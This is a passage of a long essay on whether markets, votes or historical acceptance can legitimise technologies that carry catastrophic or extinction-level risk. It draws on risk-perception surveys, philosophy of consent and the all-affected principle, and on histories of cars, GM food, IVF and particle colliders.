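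Half of the judgments were that an item should be safer, 40 percent that its present risk was about right, and 10 percent that the risk could be higher. If society had already found an acceptable balance, as Starr believed, most people should have been content with existing risks. Perceived risk had no clear relationship to perceived benefit, but acceptable risk rose somewhat with benefit, with correlations of 0.42 in one group and 0.31 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match. So the survey gave some support to Starr's idea that people tolerate more risk for more benefit, but not to his assumption that existing risks already reflect that tradeoff.

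In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reviewed this survey and later ones and concluded that people were not satisfied with how markets and regulators had balanced risk against benefit. They also found that what people would accept depended on familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe, as well as voluntariness. Experts' judgments of risk closely followed the number of deaths in an average year. Other people could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their judgments of risk also reflected concerns such as threats to future generations. Starr measured risk by an average death rate, which leaves out all such concerns.

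The sample of 76 was small and unusual, since League members were a politically active and generally liberal group. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey in August 2013 with Americans recruited online, 75 of whom gave usable answers. People ranked the 30 items in nearly the same order as before, with correlations between the two studies of 0.91 for benefits and 0.83 for risks. But they were much more content with the risks. The share of judgments that an item should be safer had fallen to 25.8 percent, while 66.4 percent of judgments were that the present risk was acceptable. The link between acceptable risk and benefit had disappeared.

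These results give the executive's position some support. By 2013, participants judged the risk to be fine or thought it could be higher in about three-quarters of cases. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the most likely reason is that regulation and better technology had made many of the items safer. That would be the kind of correction Starr described, although part of it came from public decisions. A different kind of sample might also explain the change. The figure for any single item is weak evidence, because some of the answers look odd. For example, the group that had judged risks wanted skiing to be about twelve times safer but thought handguns were close to acceptable.

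Surveys also have a weakness, because respondents can ask for more safety without giving anything up. The researchers tried to address this by telling participants to treat a risk as acceptable if making it safer was not worth the cost. They also described the task as "not unlike the task you face when you vote on legislation" about nuclear power, handguns or highway safety. Participants were therefore answering a different question from the one a shopper faces, which may explain some of the gap between what people do and what they say they would accept.

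### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff centered his book *The Economy of the Earth* (1988) on this difference. He argued that people have two kinds of preference. They pursue what they want for themselves as consumers, but as citizens they form views about what their community ought to do and offer reasons that others can dispute.

His best-known example concerns Mineral King, a wild valley in California where Disney had planned a large ski resort. Sagoff asked his students whether they would visit the valley if it stayed a wilderness, and few said they would. Many more liked the idea of skiing there. Then he asked whether the resort should be built, and nearly all said no. An economist who studied only what the students would buy might have concluded that they wanted the resort.

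Sagoff did not think the students were confused. He thought it was a category mistake to answer a public question by adding up what people will pay, like deciding whether a defendant is guilty by asking how much each juror would pay for a conviction. Jurors may have strong wishes about the outcome, but their job is to judge the evidence.

A skeptic could reply that the students' ideals were easy to hold, since most of them would probably never have had to give up a ski trip. It is easy to vote for a high standard when someone else makes the sacrifice. That is a reason to make sure that people who vote on a technology know what they would lose without it, but it doesn't turn their purchases into votes. The students who wanted to ski were saying how they would spend their own weekends, which doesn't settle what should happen to the valley.

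Buying also differs from voting because a customer can accept a danger only for herself. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality. In *Acceptable Risk* (1994), Fischhoff compares two people who live beside the same hazardous plant. One is a middle-aged worker there who chose the house because it was cheap and saved a nerve-racking commute. The other is a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant opened next door. Both are exposed to the same emissions, but only the worker chose to live there and got something in return.

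Fischhoff proposes that a technology is acceptable to society only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, can approve a project when the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. He admits that his very demanding standard would need compromises in practice. The imagined firm might meet it for some people who aren't customers, for example if the product lowers the price of food. But its sales figures cover only customers, so nobody can tell from them whether a farmer in another country is better or worse off.

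### The buyer who would vote for a ban

Sagoff's students applied different values as consumers and as citizens. But a person's purchases and votes can conflict even if she applies the same values to both and cares only about herself.

Suppose a product has a billion users, and each gains $300 a year from it. Together they create a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. Each user who quit for a year would cut that chance by one in a trillion. Suppose also that one user values her life at $10 million, meaning she would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying. This is an ordinary figure. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines advised analysts to use a central value of $4.8 million in 1990 dollars (EPA 2017), which is somewhat more than $10 million today.

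If she quits, the reduction in risk is worth a trillionth of $10 million to her, or $0.00001. Quitting would cost her $300, so she keeps buying. Then someone proposes a law banning all use of the product. The ban would also cost her $300, but removing the whole one-in-a-thousand risk is worth $10,000 to her, so she would vote for it.

Every other user is in the same position, so all billion of them buy the product and would vote to ban it. This is not irrational or hypocritical, because a user's purchasing decision changes only her own use, while her vote helps decide everyone's. Someone who uses an AI chatbot every day and wants strict limits on the company behind it may be reasoning the same way.

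The table adds a second case, in which the product is a thousand times safer.

| Yearly risk from all use | Value to her of quitting alone | Value to her of a ban | Cost to her of either | Does she buy? | Does she vote for a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.00001 | $10,000 | $300 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 1 million | $0.00000001 | $10 | $300 | Yes | No |

The firm sells the same amount in both cases, so an official who saw only the sales could not tell whether the users would unanimously ban the product or unanimously defend it. The result doesn't depend much on the dollar value assigned to her life. At $1 million, ending the larger risk would still be worth $1,000 to her, more than three times what the product is worth to her.

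Her vote is as unlikely to change anything as her purchase, since one ballot among a billion almost never decides the result. That may be a reason for her to stay at home. But quitting costs her $300 whatever other people do, while voting for the ban costs her $300 only if the ban passes, and then she also gets the $10,000 worth of safety. If she votes at all, she has no selfish reason to vote against it.

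Her selfishness does matter to the first half of the example, because the risk she adds falls on about eight billion people. If each of their lives is also worth $10 million, her year of use gains her $300 and imposes an expected cost of $80,000 on the rest of the world. If she gave strangers' lives even half a percent of the weight she gives her own, she would count that cost as $400 and quit.

The executive might respond that most people care at least that much about strangers, so their continued buying shows they think the risk is small. That follows only if users know the estimate and think about their purchases this way, and hardly anyone calculates the expected deaths worldwide from a subscription. Users may also believe that the firm would run its process with or without them. The price doesn't include the $80,000, so a shopper who only compares the price with what she gets won't consider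 it.

### What heavy use does show

The case for markets is strongest where people can see a danger and avoid it. Economists in the tradition of Friedrich Hayek argue that prices combine what millions of people know about their own lives, which no legislature could collect. A commuter knows what an hour is worth to her, and a patient knows how much a symptom hurts. These judgments differ from person to person, and a market lets people act on their own judgments when a public vote might override them.

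Jobs provide good evidence for this argument. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, estimates that firms must pay between $3 million and $6 million in extra wages for each expected death at work. Workers also learn about risks on the job, and many who dislike what they find leave. Otway and Cohen's coal mine example shows that such wage comparisons can mislead, but danger very likely affects the wages people will accept.

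Safety can also improve without government regulation. Viscusi (2024) notes that accident rates at home and deaths at work fell throughout the twentieth century, beginning long before the government regulated either. Motor vehicles were an exception because people drove much more. These declines are evidence against the view that businesses reduce dangers only when a law forces them to, though they do not prove that the market caused the improvement, since people were also getting richer and medicine was improving.

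The underlying principle, according to a second Cato Institute article, is that each person can reach any level of perceived injury risk by choosing among activities and goods. Someone who thinks foundry work is too dangerous can take an office job to avoid that danger. But no combination of jobs and purchases protects anyone from a catastrophe that kills everyone. A customer who leaves the imagined firm still faces almost exactly the same risk, so she has no reason to demand a discount for it, and the firm doesn't face the higher wages or lost sales that would show it the risk is too high.

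Customers can also act together through boycotts, which are often over harms to strangers rather than to the customers themselves. A large boycott would be strong evidence that users object to what a firm is doing. The lack of one, like the lack of protest, is much weaker evidence that they accept it, since each person who joins gives up the product for a tiny reduction in risk. People who never bought the product can't join a boycott, and even a very successful one might do little to reduce the risk. If 100 million of the billion users quit, the yearly risk would fall only from ten in ten thousand to nine in ten thousand.

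Heavy use is still evidence of benefit, and the firm's opponents should not dismiss it. People rarely keep paying for something that is worth less to them than its price. In the example, a ban would cost users a total of $300 billion a year, and some would lose far more than the average. A legislature that ignored this could easily ban something it should have allowed. If the product were worth $12,000 a year to the woman in the example instead of $300, she would vote to keep it, even with a one-in-a-thousand chance that it would kill her.

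A legislature deciding about the product would do well to start by using sales figures to estimate what users would lose without it. It would then have to ask engineers how large the risk is, and people who don't use the product whether they are willing to bear it.

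## Can anyone authorize a risk to all of humanity?

If a legislature asked people who don't use the imagined firm's product whether they would bear its risk, some would refuse. If one refusal were enough to stop the firm, nobody could authorize a risk to all of humanity, because someone among eight billion people will always object. If one refusal isn't enough, the executive can fairly ask whose refusals count and how many it would take to stop the firm.

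### The paralysis problem

Everyone puts strangers at some risk. A driver might hit a pedestrian, and someone who lights a gas stove might blow up the flat next door. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates a person's rights. If even the smallest chance violates them, nobody may drive or light a gas stove without permission from everyone nearby. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

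According to *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, people commonly think it wrong to drive with a one-in-ten chance of running over a pedestrian but acceptable if the chance is one in a billion. Nobody has found a credible way to set a limit between the two, below which a risk violates nobody's rights. It is also odd to set a limit without considering the purpose of the risk, since a one-in-a-million chance of killing a bystander seems fine for an ambulance but not for a prank.

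A limit of this kind also works badly for risks that reach everyone. Suppose people have a right only against risks of death above one in a million. A firm that imposes half that risk on every human being would violate nobody's rights, even if the risk is of extinction. A thousand such firms would together create a risk of about one in 2,000, even though each stayed under the limit.

Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, tries to avoid forbidding all risky action, but does not set a numerical limit on risk. He argues that people have a right not to be exposed to serious risks by others without sufficient reason, but also a limited right to do things that endanger others. Careful driving is permissible because the driver can control the danger and normally no one is harmed. A risk needs special justification if nobody controls it, if money could not make up for the harm, or if it could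 harm a great many people.

Steigleder accepts a few such justifications. A risk can be justified if the people exposed to it have explicitly agreed. In an emergency, a small risk to some people can be justified if it is the only way to save others from nearly certain harm. A permanent practice, such as a market economy, can also be justified if it protects everyone's rights better than they would be protected without it. But society must then act as an insurer for people who are unlucky, and it may not endanger some people just to give others more opportunities. The imagined firm would struggle to meet these conditions. Its product may do nothing to protect a farmer in another country, and human extinction would leave no society to act as an insurer.

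### Why groups can't give informed consent

A surgeon needs a patient's informed consent, and the patient can refuse for any reason. Several writers have tried to extend this standard to engineering, land use and business. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that it does not work for groups. A company usually can't identify exactly whom a project will affect, and it isn't realistic to give each affected person a veto. Hansson's most important objection is that the standard focuses on whether people accept a finished proposal, when they should be able to take part in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives.

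An extinction-level risk affects everyone, so identifying the affected group is no longer a problem. But giving each person a veto is even less realistic with eight billion people. *Risk Ethics* argues that if every member of society could block any action that exposed them to risk, a few people could create "a society of stalemates" at everyone else's expense. Some philosophers instead ask what people would agree to in an ideal situation, but this has not made risks easier to judge, because people disagree about the answer.

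If Hansson's argument holds, a critic can't object simply that the firm lacks everyone's consent, since every airline and power station lacks it too. The executive still can't rely on the agreement of fifty million individual customers. Hansson allows that informed consent may suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees, but a risk to everyone needs some way of deciding for the group. The dispute is then about which way of deciding is legitimate.

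His objection about finished proposals applies especially to informal acceptance, because shoppers and bystanders can only react to a product that the firm has already designed. A yes-or-no referendum has a milder version of the same fault. A legislature can avoid it by asking for a safer design.

### What 8,000 expected deaths leave out

Suppose the firm's engineers improve the process until it carries a single one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. Multiplying that chance by the population gives 8,000 expected deaths. This is an average, since either nobody dies or everyone does.

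Some people would judge the risk by this figure alone. The standard utilitarian approach is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the action with the best total. If the product is a medicine that would save 20,000 lives, refusing it out of a special horror of extinction would lead to 12,000 more deaths on average. The figure is also not unusual for an industrial society. By Starr's estimate of four deaths a year for each large power station, 2,000 stations would have caused 8,000 deaths a year.

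Others think the figure is far too low because it includes only people alive now. Suppose humanity would otherwise continue for 100,000 years, with eight billion people at a time, each living 80 years. About ten trillion people would then live, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of ten million lives.

The probability estimate may also be wrong. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the engineers have misunderstood their process and that the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about eleven in a million, and the expected toll rises from 8,000 to about 88,000. Nearly all of that toll comes from the possibility that the engineers are mistaken, so a regulator would learn more by checking their reasoning than by asking for a more precise estimate.

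A utilitarian can accept both corrections and still judge a risk by the total. A different objection is that no total can settle whether a risk is acceptable, because it matters who exposes whom to the danger. Multiplying deaths by probabilities gives the same result whether someone risks her own life for profit or a stranger's.

*Risk Ethics* sets out Hansson's account of this conflict. What he calls the collectivist principle allows exposing a person to a risk if and only if a benefit to that person or to others outweighs it. Under the individualist principle, the benefit has to go to the person who bears the risk. The user in the earlier example would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying. If everyone felt the same, the collectivist principle would allow the process once its total benefits passed $80 billion, even if a few countries received all of them, so it can sacrifice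 individuals. The individualist principle would forbid the process as long as one farmer somewhere received less than $10 worth, which brings back the veto. Hansson thinks risk ethics needs a compromise between the two principles, but under any compromise someone still has to decide how far other people's gains can justify a risk to the farmer.

### When nobody is left

Extinction differs from other irreversible harms because it leaves nobody to respond. People let each other drive even though every death is irreversible, but after a fatal crash, an insurer can pay the victim's family, a court can punish the driver, and a council can lower the speed limit.

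*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes, among other things, that it is wrong to impose a risk of damage that exceeds what people could realistically repair. A harm that leaves nobody to repair it seems to be the clearest case of such damage.

Companies take care partly because they expect their victims to sue, and a firm that poisons a town may owe the residents billions. But extinction would also leave no one to sue, so a firm's expected liability for it is zero, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the firm no reason to spend money on reducing the risk. Precautions, like the withdrawal of provisional permission, have to come before the accident, so a public authority has to impose them.

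Irreversibility is a problem for democracies as well. People who lose a vote often accept the result because they can try again at the next election, but a catastrophe could come first. A legislature can partly deal with this by forbidding the process until it knows more, since it can lift a ban later. But a ban can also do irreversible harm. If the product is a medicine, patients could die before the ban is lifted.

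### Who should have a say?

Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, borrow an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas uses an enormous gun to spread sulfur in the atmosphere and cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Fung and Gray ask whether people in the harmed countries should have any say even if the United States is well governed and its citizens fully support the project.

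Under the all-affected principle, everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. The idea dates back at least to the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, which contains the maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl called it very likely the best general principle available for deciding whom a democracy should include. But he also saw that it could have strange results. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the outcomes mattered so much to them.

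The principle is also vague about who counts as affected. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether it should cover people whose interests a decision actually, probably or only possibly affects. Robert Goodin, a political theorist who defends the principle, argued in 2007 that it must cover everyone possibly affected. Often nobody can tell whom a decision will actually affect until after it is made, which is too late to decide who gets a vote. And since any dollar spent on one thing could have gone to another, almost every decision possibly affects almost everyone. Goodin concluded that, in principle, the world should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything," though he admitted that this was impractical.

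Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, replies that people wanted the principle as a way to draw boundaries between electorates, and that Goodin's version leaves no such boundaries. He also worries about including too many people. If a million outsiders can vote on something that matters only to a thousand residents, the residents no longer govern themselves.

These objections are much weaker for an extinction-level risk. Everyone has a life at stake, so nobody is an outsider, and there is less need for theorists' complicated schemes for giving extra votes to people with more to lose. Some people would gain more from the product, and a child may lose more years than a pensioner, but equal votes are a reasonable approximation of what each person has at stake.

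A defender of national decisions could appeal to the principle's main rival, the view that people should have a vote on the laws to which they are subject, which Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) examine in *Enfranchising all subjected*. If Canada licenses the firm, the license becomes part of the law that Canadians must obey, but a farmer in Kenya does not have to obey it. On this view, she has no claim to vote on the license, even though the firm's process might kill her.

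But Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that states increasingly apply their laws to foreigners abroad, for example by claiming the right to prosecute people who plan terrorism anywhere in the world. If Canada would prosecute a Kenyan for organizing sabotage of the plant from Nairobi, it subjects Kenyans to at least part of its law. So even this principle might give foreigners some say.

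### People who may never be born

Future people can't vote on the firm's process, and if it ends humanity they will never exist. Some philosophers have suggested reserving seats in legislatures for representatives of future generations. Tännsjö objects in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation* that future people could never hold these representatives responsible. Lagerspetz denies that such seats would let the unborn participate, but he accepts that they might lead to morally better decisions.

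Tännsjö also doubts that the all-affected principle covers future people. Any large political decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries nobody alive would have existed if the decision had gone the other way. If their lives are worth living, those people can't complain that the decision made them worse off. Extinction would leave no future people to complain, and Tännsjö does not think that failing to bring people into existence affects them.

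This argument removes trillions of possible objectors, which the executive might welcome. But Tännsjö believes that an action can be wrong even if it wrongs nobody in particular. His example is leaving nuclear waste that lowers the quality of life of people who would not otherwise have existed. If he is right, nobody needs to vote on behalf of the unborn, but people alive now still have to judge whether it is wrong to risk there being no future people.

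### Jonas's rule

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that nobody may take a risk with all of humanity. His essay *Technology and Responsibility* argued that modern technology had raised moral questions without precedent in traditional ethics, a subject he also covered in his book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (first published in German in 1979). According to *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas thought that earlier ethics dealt with the foreseeable effects of people's actions on those around them and left the distant results to chance or fate. Once people could change the whole world without being able to predict how, he thought they needed a new rule that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never become a stake in the hazards of action.

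Jonas modeled this duty on the care that parents owe a newborn child, which does not depend on consent. He also considered what would follow if later generations had lost their human dignity and did not mind. He wrote that "the absence of protest would then itself be the gravest accusation," because one generation can shape what the next one wants. In his view, the public silence that the executive treats as a reason to go ahead could be part of the damage.

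If Jonas is right, even a unanimous vote of everyone alive could not authorize the firm's process. His position is much stricter than the rule a German court applied to nuclear power, under which the more serious a possible harm is, the less likely it must be.

The main objection is that Jonas's rule forbids too much. Suppose an asteroid has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting the Earth and ending humanity. Engineers can deflect it, but the attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. Read literally, the rule forbids the attempt, even though it would make extinction about a thousand times less likely. If doing nothing also counts as staking humanity's existence, the rule forbids both options.

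There is a more sensible way to read Jonas. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he was reacting against the belief that people must improve the human condition whatever the consequences. His rule could therefore forbid gambling with humanity's existence to improve the human condition, but allow a risk taken to avoid a greater threat to that existence. Steigleder similarly thinks people should prefer too much precaution against catastrophic risks to too little, unless the precautions carry catastrophic risks themselves.

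This version deals with the asteroid, but it does not set a level below which a risk can be ignored. Almost any new drug, crop or laboratory method has some tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends humanity. A rule against every such chance would bring back the paralysis problem. It would also set no limit on what a society should spend on preventing extinction, even if the money came from hospitals.

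The executive could also use the exception. Suppose humanity faces a three-in-a-million risk of extinction from disease, and the firm's product would cut it to one in a million while adding a one-in-a-million risk of its own. The total risk would fall to two in a million, so even a follower of Jonas might approve. But the firm would profit if people believed these numbers, so someone outside the firm has to check them.

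### The symmetry objection

The executive can reasonably reply that a national vote doesn't provide humanity's consent either. Foreigners and future people can't take part, and the citizens who vote no have not agreed.

Suppose the firm operates in a country of 100 million people, where all 50 million of its customers live. Of the 8,000 expected deaths, 100 would be in the country as a whole, including 50 among the customers. The other 7,900 would be abroad. Letting the whole country decide, instead of only the customers, would raise the deciding group's share of the expected deaths from about 0.6 percent to only 1.25 percent. If the product would save 500 of the country's citizens, selfish voters would approve it by a wide margin.

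The domestic minority can also object. Even in the kind of community that Locke thought a majority could bind, some matters are beyond the majority's authority, as Goodin notes, because democratic government is limited. If a person's life is one of these matters, 51 percent of voters cannot gamble with the lives of the other 49 percent. But democracies build roads knowing that some of the people who opposed them will die in crashes, so an absolute limit on risking lives would again leave governments unable to act.

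The all-affected principle doesn't automatically favor a national vote either. Lagerspetz points out that if the whole world can't decide something, the principle doesn't imply that a single country is the next best group to decide it. Tännsjö goes further and suggests that if a vote can't include everyone, "it might be better to include none," because a partial vote may favor the people it includes.

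The symmetry objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks one country's legislature can fully authorize a risk to all of humanity, but it does not give the firm permission. If two people each try to sell a third person's house, neither gains the right to sell it by proving that the other lacks that right. The executive would still have to explain why a firm may go ahead with a risk that nobody has authorized. The paralysis problem provides such an explanation for driving and cooking, because ordinary life would stop without them, but it would continue if one firm had to wait.

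### What a vote still adds

If a national vote hardly increases the share of endangered people who take part, its value must come partly from equality, since a citizen who would never use the product counts as much as its best customer. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, argues that having a say lets people join others in reducing the risks to their lives, and that without it they are likely to be subject to forces they can't control. Citizens who lose the vote still have this say, because they can campaign, propose conditions and try to change the decision.

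A vote can also make the reasons for a decision public. A legislature that holds hearings can make the firm publish its risk estimate and answer questions about it, and foreign scientists can then check it for mistakes even though they have no vote. By contrast, customers don't have to give a reason for buying the product, and the firm doesn't have to reply to people who don't buy it.

Better reasons matter because a larger electorate is not always more likely to be right. Tännsjö thinks that, for moral decisions about the future, democracy is more useful for finding the right answer than for adding up interests. He relies on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, that figure falls to about 2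 percent. Voters who have heard only the firm's advertising could easily be more likely to be wrong than right, and asking more of them would then make the majority even less likely to be right.

After the vote, citizens can remove the politicians who approved the process, but they can't remove the firm's executive. Foreigners can't vote those politicians out, but their governments can negotiate with the country, impose sanctions on it or sign a treaty with it. A legislature can also give inspectors the power to enter the plant and shut it down, whereas a public that merely stops tolerating the process can't make the firm stop.

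Not every vote provides these things. If a legislature approved the process in an afternoon, without seeing the estimate or keeping any power to intervene, its vote would add little beyond a formal show of equality. Even the best national procedure leaves out people outside the country, who face 7,900 of the 8,000 expected deaths.

A country can reduce this gap without waiting for a world government by requiring its regulator to count a foreign death the same as a domestic one and to hear evidence from other countries. Fung and Gray describe a duty to consider the interests of the people affected as a weaker form of influence than a vote, but here it would make the regulator weigh the benefits against 8,000 expected deaths instead of 100.

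Goodin would go further and create a higher tier of government with limited powers, in which elected representatives would decide matters that cross borders. Others have proposed a global assembly. A treaty would be more familiar. If countries with a combined population of six billion jointly approved the process through their legislatures, 6,000 of the 8,000 expected deaths would be among the people they represent. The remaining two billion people could still object that nobody had asked them, but the signatories could invite their countries to join and give them a say in the terms.

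## Did earlier technologies gain legitimacy without a vote?

The executive can argue that the critic, in asking for a treaty among countries with six billion people, is holding the imagined firm to a standard that almost no technology has met. Nobody demanded nearly as much of the first telephone company, and no electorate voted to allow refrigerators or computers. Tim Berners-Lee did not need the public's permission when he invented the World Wide Web in 1989 to help his physics laboratory manage information.

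### The argument from history

The strongest form of the argument is an objection to requiring a public decision at all, not just to treating old and new industries differently. If only a public decision can make a technology legitimate, the people who introduced telephones, antibiotics and computers had no right to do so, which hardly anyone believes. The public came to see these technologies as legitimate by using them, and legislators dealt with particular problems as they appeared.

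The executive can add that people had to start using cars before legislatures could vote on them sensibly. In 1900 nobody knew what a steering column does to a driver's chest in a crash, or that cars would let millions of people live in suburbs. People learned these things by driving, and a legislature that voted earlier would have been guessing. An early vote might also have let railways and stable owners block cars before there were many customers to defend them.

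Starr used history to estimate how much danger people accept, while the executive is using it to show who may decide. The executive's argument also requires that earlier technologies spread without public decisions and that later acceptance made them legitimate.

### The motor car

Carmakers were selling to the public by the 1890s, and the US recorded its millionth traffic death in 1951, but Congress did not provide for national car safety standards until 1966.

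Lawmakers were involved with cars from the start, although these dates make it look as if cars spread first and were regulated much later. Until 1896, British law required someone to walk in front of any self-propelled vehicle on the road and limited it to four miles an hour, so Parliament had to change the law before motoring was practical. Connecticut set speed limits for cars in 1901, and other states soon required number plates and driving licenses. People hit by a careless driver could already sue under ordinary negligence law. In 1916 New York's highest court also let an injured driver sue Buick over a defective wheel, even though he had bought the car from a dealer.

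Some places held public votes on cars. The Swiss canton of Graubünden banned them in 1900, and its voters repeatedly refused to lift the ban until 1925. In Cincinnati, more than 40,000 residents signed a petition to require every car to have a device limiting it to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers campaigned hard against the proposal, and voters rejected it in 1923.

People who bought cars accepted a danger to themselves in return for getting around faster, but pedestrians had not agreed to the danger cars posed to them. Many of the people killed by cars in American cities in the 1920s were on foot, and a good number were children who were used to playing in the street.

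Americans slowly succeeded in making driving safer. Deaths per mile driven fell by more than three-quarters between 1921 and 1966, without any federal safety standard, and by more than three-quarters again over the next fifty years. The earlier fall supports the executive's argument, although state laws, better roads and better medicine probably all contributed to it. The later fall followed a public campaign, congressional hearings and binding rules for manufacturers. Both depended on survivors who could count the dead, examine the wrecks, sue and vote.

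So the car spread with far more public decision-making than the executive suggests. Still, no legislature voted on whether driving would be worth a million deaths, and the local votes in Graubünden and Cincinnati were exceptions.

### Genetically modified food

Genetically modified food is closer to what the executive has in mind, at least in the United States. In 1986 the federal government decided that existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests were enough to regulate it. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration said it would treat most food from modified plants like any other food. Developers could consult the agency before selling a product but usually did not have to, and the product needed no special label. When farmers began planting modified soybeans on a large scale in 1996, officials who answered to elected politicians had decided how to regulate them, but Congress had passed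 no law on the subject.

The farmers knew what they were buying, but most shoppers did not. *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, a set of lecture notes, reports that about three-quarters of processed food contains modified ingredients. Yet in a 2006 survey by the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, 60 percent of Americans thought they had never eaten any. A food company could not have taken steady sales as approval of modified ingredients, because many of its customers did not know they were eating them.

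The best-known mistake involved StarLink, a genetically modified corn that regulators had allowed only as animal feed because they could not rule out that it caused allergies. In 2000 campaigners found it in taco shells. Companies recalled about 300 products, and the developer stopped selling the seed. Health officials tested people who had reported reactions and found no evidence that the corn was responsible. Congress passed a national labeling law for genetically modified food in 2016, twenty years after the first big harvests of modified crops.

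British shoppers at first seemed just as content. From 1996, two supermarket chains sold a clearly labeled purée made from genetically modified tomatoes, which was cheaper than ordinary purée and sold well. Then unlabeled modified soybeans began arriving from America, while the public was still angry about official assurances over mad cow disease. By 1999, British supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own products. European law had required official approval for modified crops since 1990. Governments now stopped granting approvals, resuming only in 2004, and introduced stricter labeling rules.

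The purée shows that informal acceptance can be temporary. Its buyers knew what it was and chose it freely, but within three years their purchases were no longer a reliable sign of public acceptance.

Europe's refusal doesn't prove that public decisions are wiser. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no evidence that food from modified crops was less safe than other food, so Europeans may have given up cheaper food to avoid a danger that did not exist. But they at least knew they were making a choice, whereas most Americans accepted modified food without knowing it.

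### Winner's contracts

Critics of technology have long argued that nobody had a proper chance to decide on earlier technologies. In *The Whale and the Reactor*, the political theorist Langdon Winner compared new technologies to social contracts, "the terms of which are revealed only after the signing."

Winner illustrated this with two neighbors, one driving down a street and the other walking. The driver slows down, honks and shouts out of the window to invite his friend to dinner. The pedestrian is startled and can't hear him over the traffic. Another car honks from behind, and the driver has to move on. People who bought early cars wanted to travel faster. They did not choose streets where neighbors can't talk to each other, or a city like Los Angeles, where Winner thought just going for a walk could alarm people.

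Winner thought such changes were avoidable but that societies sleepwalked into them, asking only whether a device worked better than the last one or made a profit. In an earlier book, *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he argued that people accepted the disruption technology caused because nobody asked whether there were other possibilities. If he is right, their acceptance shows little about what they would have chosen if given alternatives.

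The executive can fairly reply that Winner's complaint applies to votes as much as to purchases, since a legislature voting on cars in 1900 would not have known the terms either. Unknown terms are less of a problem when they can be changed later, as Congress changed them for cars in 1966. But if an activity may kill everyone, nobody could change that term once it took effect.

Winner's remedy was a new kind of civic forum where experts and citizens would discuss technologies face to face. In *Still Searching*, a review of the book's second edition, Gibson (2020) called the book a "noble failure" in this respect because no grand institutions of that kind had appeared in more than thirty years.

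### Beck and faith in progress

In *Risk Society*, the sociologist Ulrich Beck (1992) tried to explain why public debate so often comes too late. He used the term "sub-politics" for decisions that change society but are made outside parliament, for example in companies, laboratories and clinics.

In Beck's account, a company plans its investment in secret because it has competitors. By the time politicians hear of the plan, the company has committed its money and hired people, so anyone who objects seems to be threatening jobs. Side effects are hard to prove at that stage, and a law against them takes years. Politicians then have to defend the results of a decision they never made. Beck pointed out that parliaments did not vote on whether to develop microelectronics or genetic technology, and at most voted on whether to support them.

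He thought the public tolerated this because it assumed technical progress was also social progress. In postwar West Germany, people could see new technology raising their standard of living, so they treated harmful side effects as separate problems, not as reasons to question the technology itself. "Faith in progress replaces voting," he wrote, because people agree in advance to consequences that nobody has described to them.

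Beck's most extreme example was medicine. West German clinics reported more than 70 births from in vitro fertilization between 1978 and 1982, and more than 500 by early 1984. The clinics already had long waiting lists while commissions around the world were still writing reports on whether doctors should do this. Beck thought a government that changed family life this much without asking parliament would cause a scandal.

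In vitro fertilization may help the executive's case more than Beck's. Many people now regard it as a great good, and a parliament voting in 1978 might have banned it. Beck admitted that nobody could study its consequences with any certainty until doctors had tried it. He also exaggerated when he wrote that saying no to progress does not change its course, since Europeans rejected genetically modified food and changed that technology's course considerably.

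His explanation of delay is more convincing, and it weakens the executive's claim that legislators deal with problems as they appear, because someone first has to notice a problem and persuade officials that it is real. Scott Lash and Brian Wynne, who introduced the English edition of Beck's book, describe British farm workers who reported that herbicides were making them ill. A government committee, mostly toxicologists, looked at laboratory studies and found no risk. When the workers returned with more medical cases, the committee dismissed them as anecdotes. After further protests, it added that the chemicals were safe if made and used correctly. The workers knew that instructions often got lost, protective clothing was poor and people sprayed in bad weather. They had learned this from using the product, as the argument from history expects, but the officials did not learn it from them.

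### Particle colliders

Cars and genetically modified food never posed a risk of killing everyone. The closest precedent for such a risk is the particle collider, which smashes subatomic particles together at nearly the speed of light so physicists can study what comes out.

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) traces the dispute to 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start a new collider. A reader named Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether it could create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but mentioned that it might produce "strangelets," hypothetical specks of an unfamiliar kind of matter. In the worst case, a strangelet would convert everything it touched into the same kind of matter until the Earth was a dense ball about a hundred meters across. Wilczek thought this was not plausible, but newspapers picked up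 the story.

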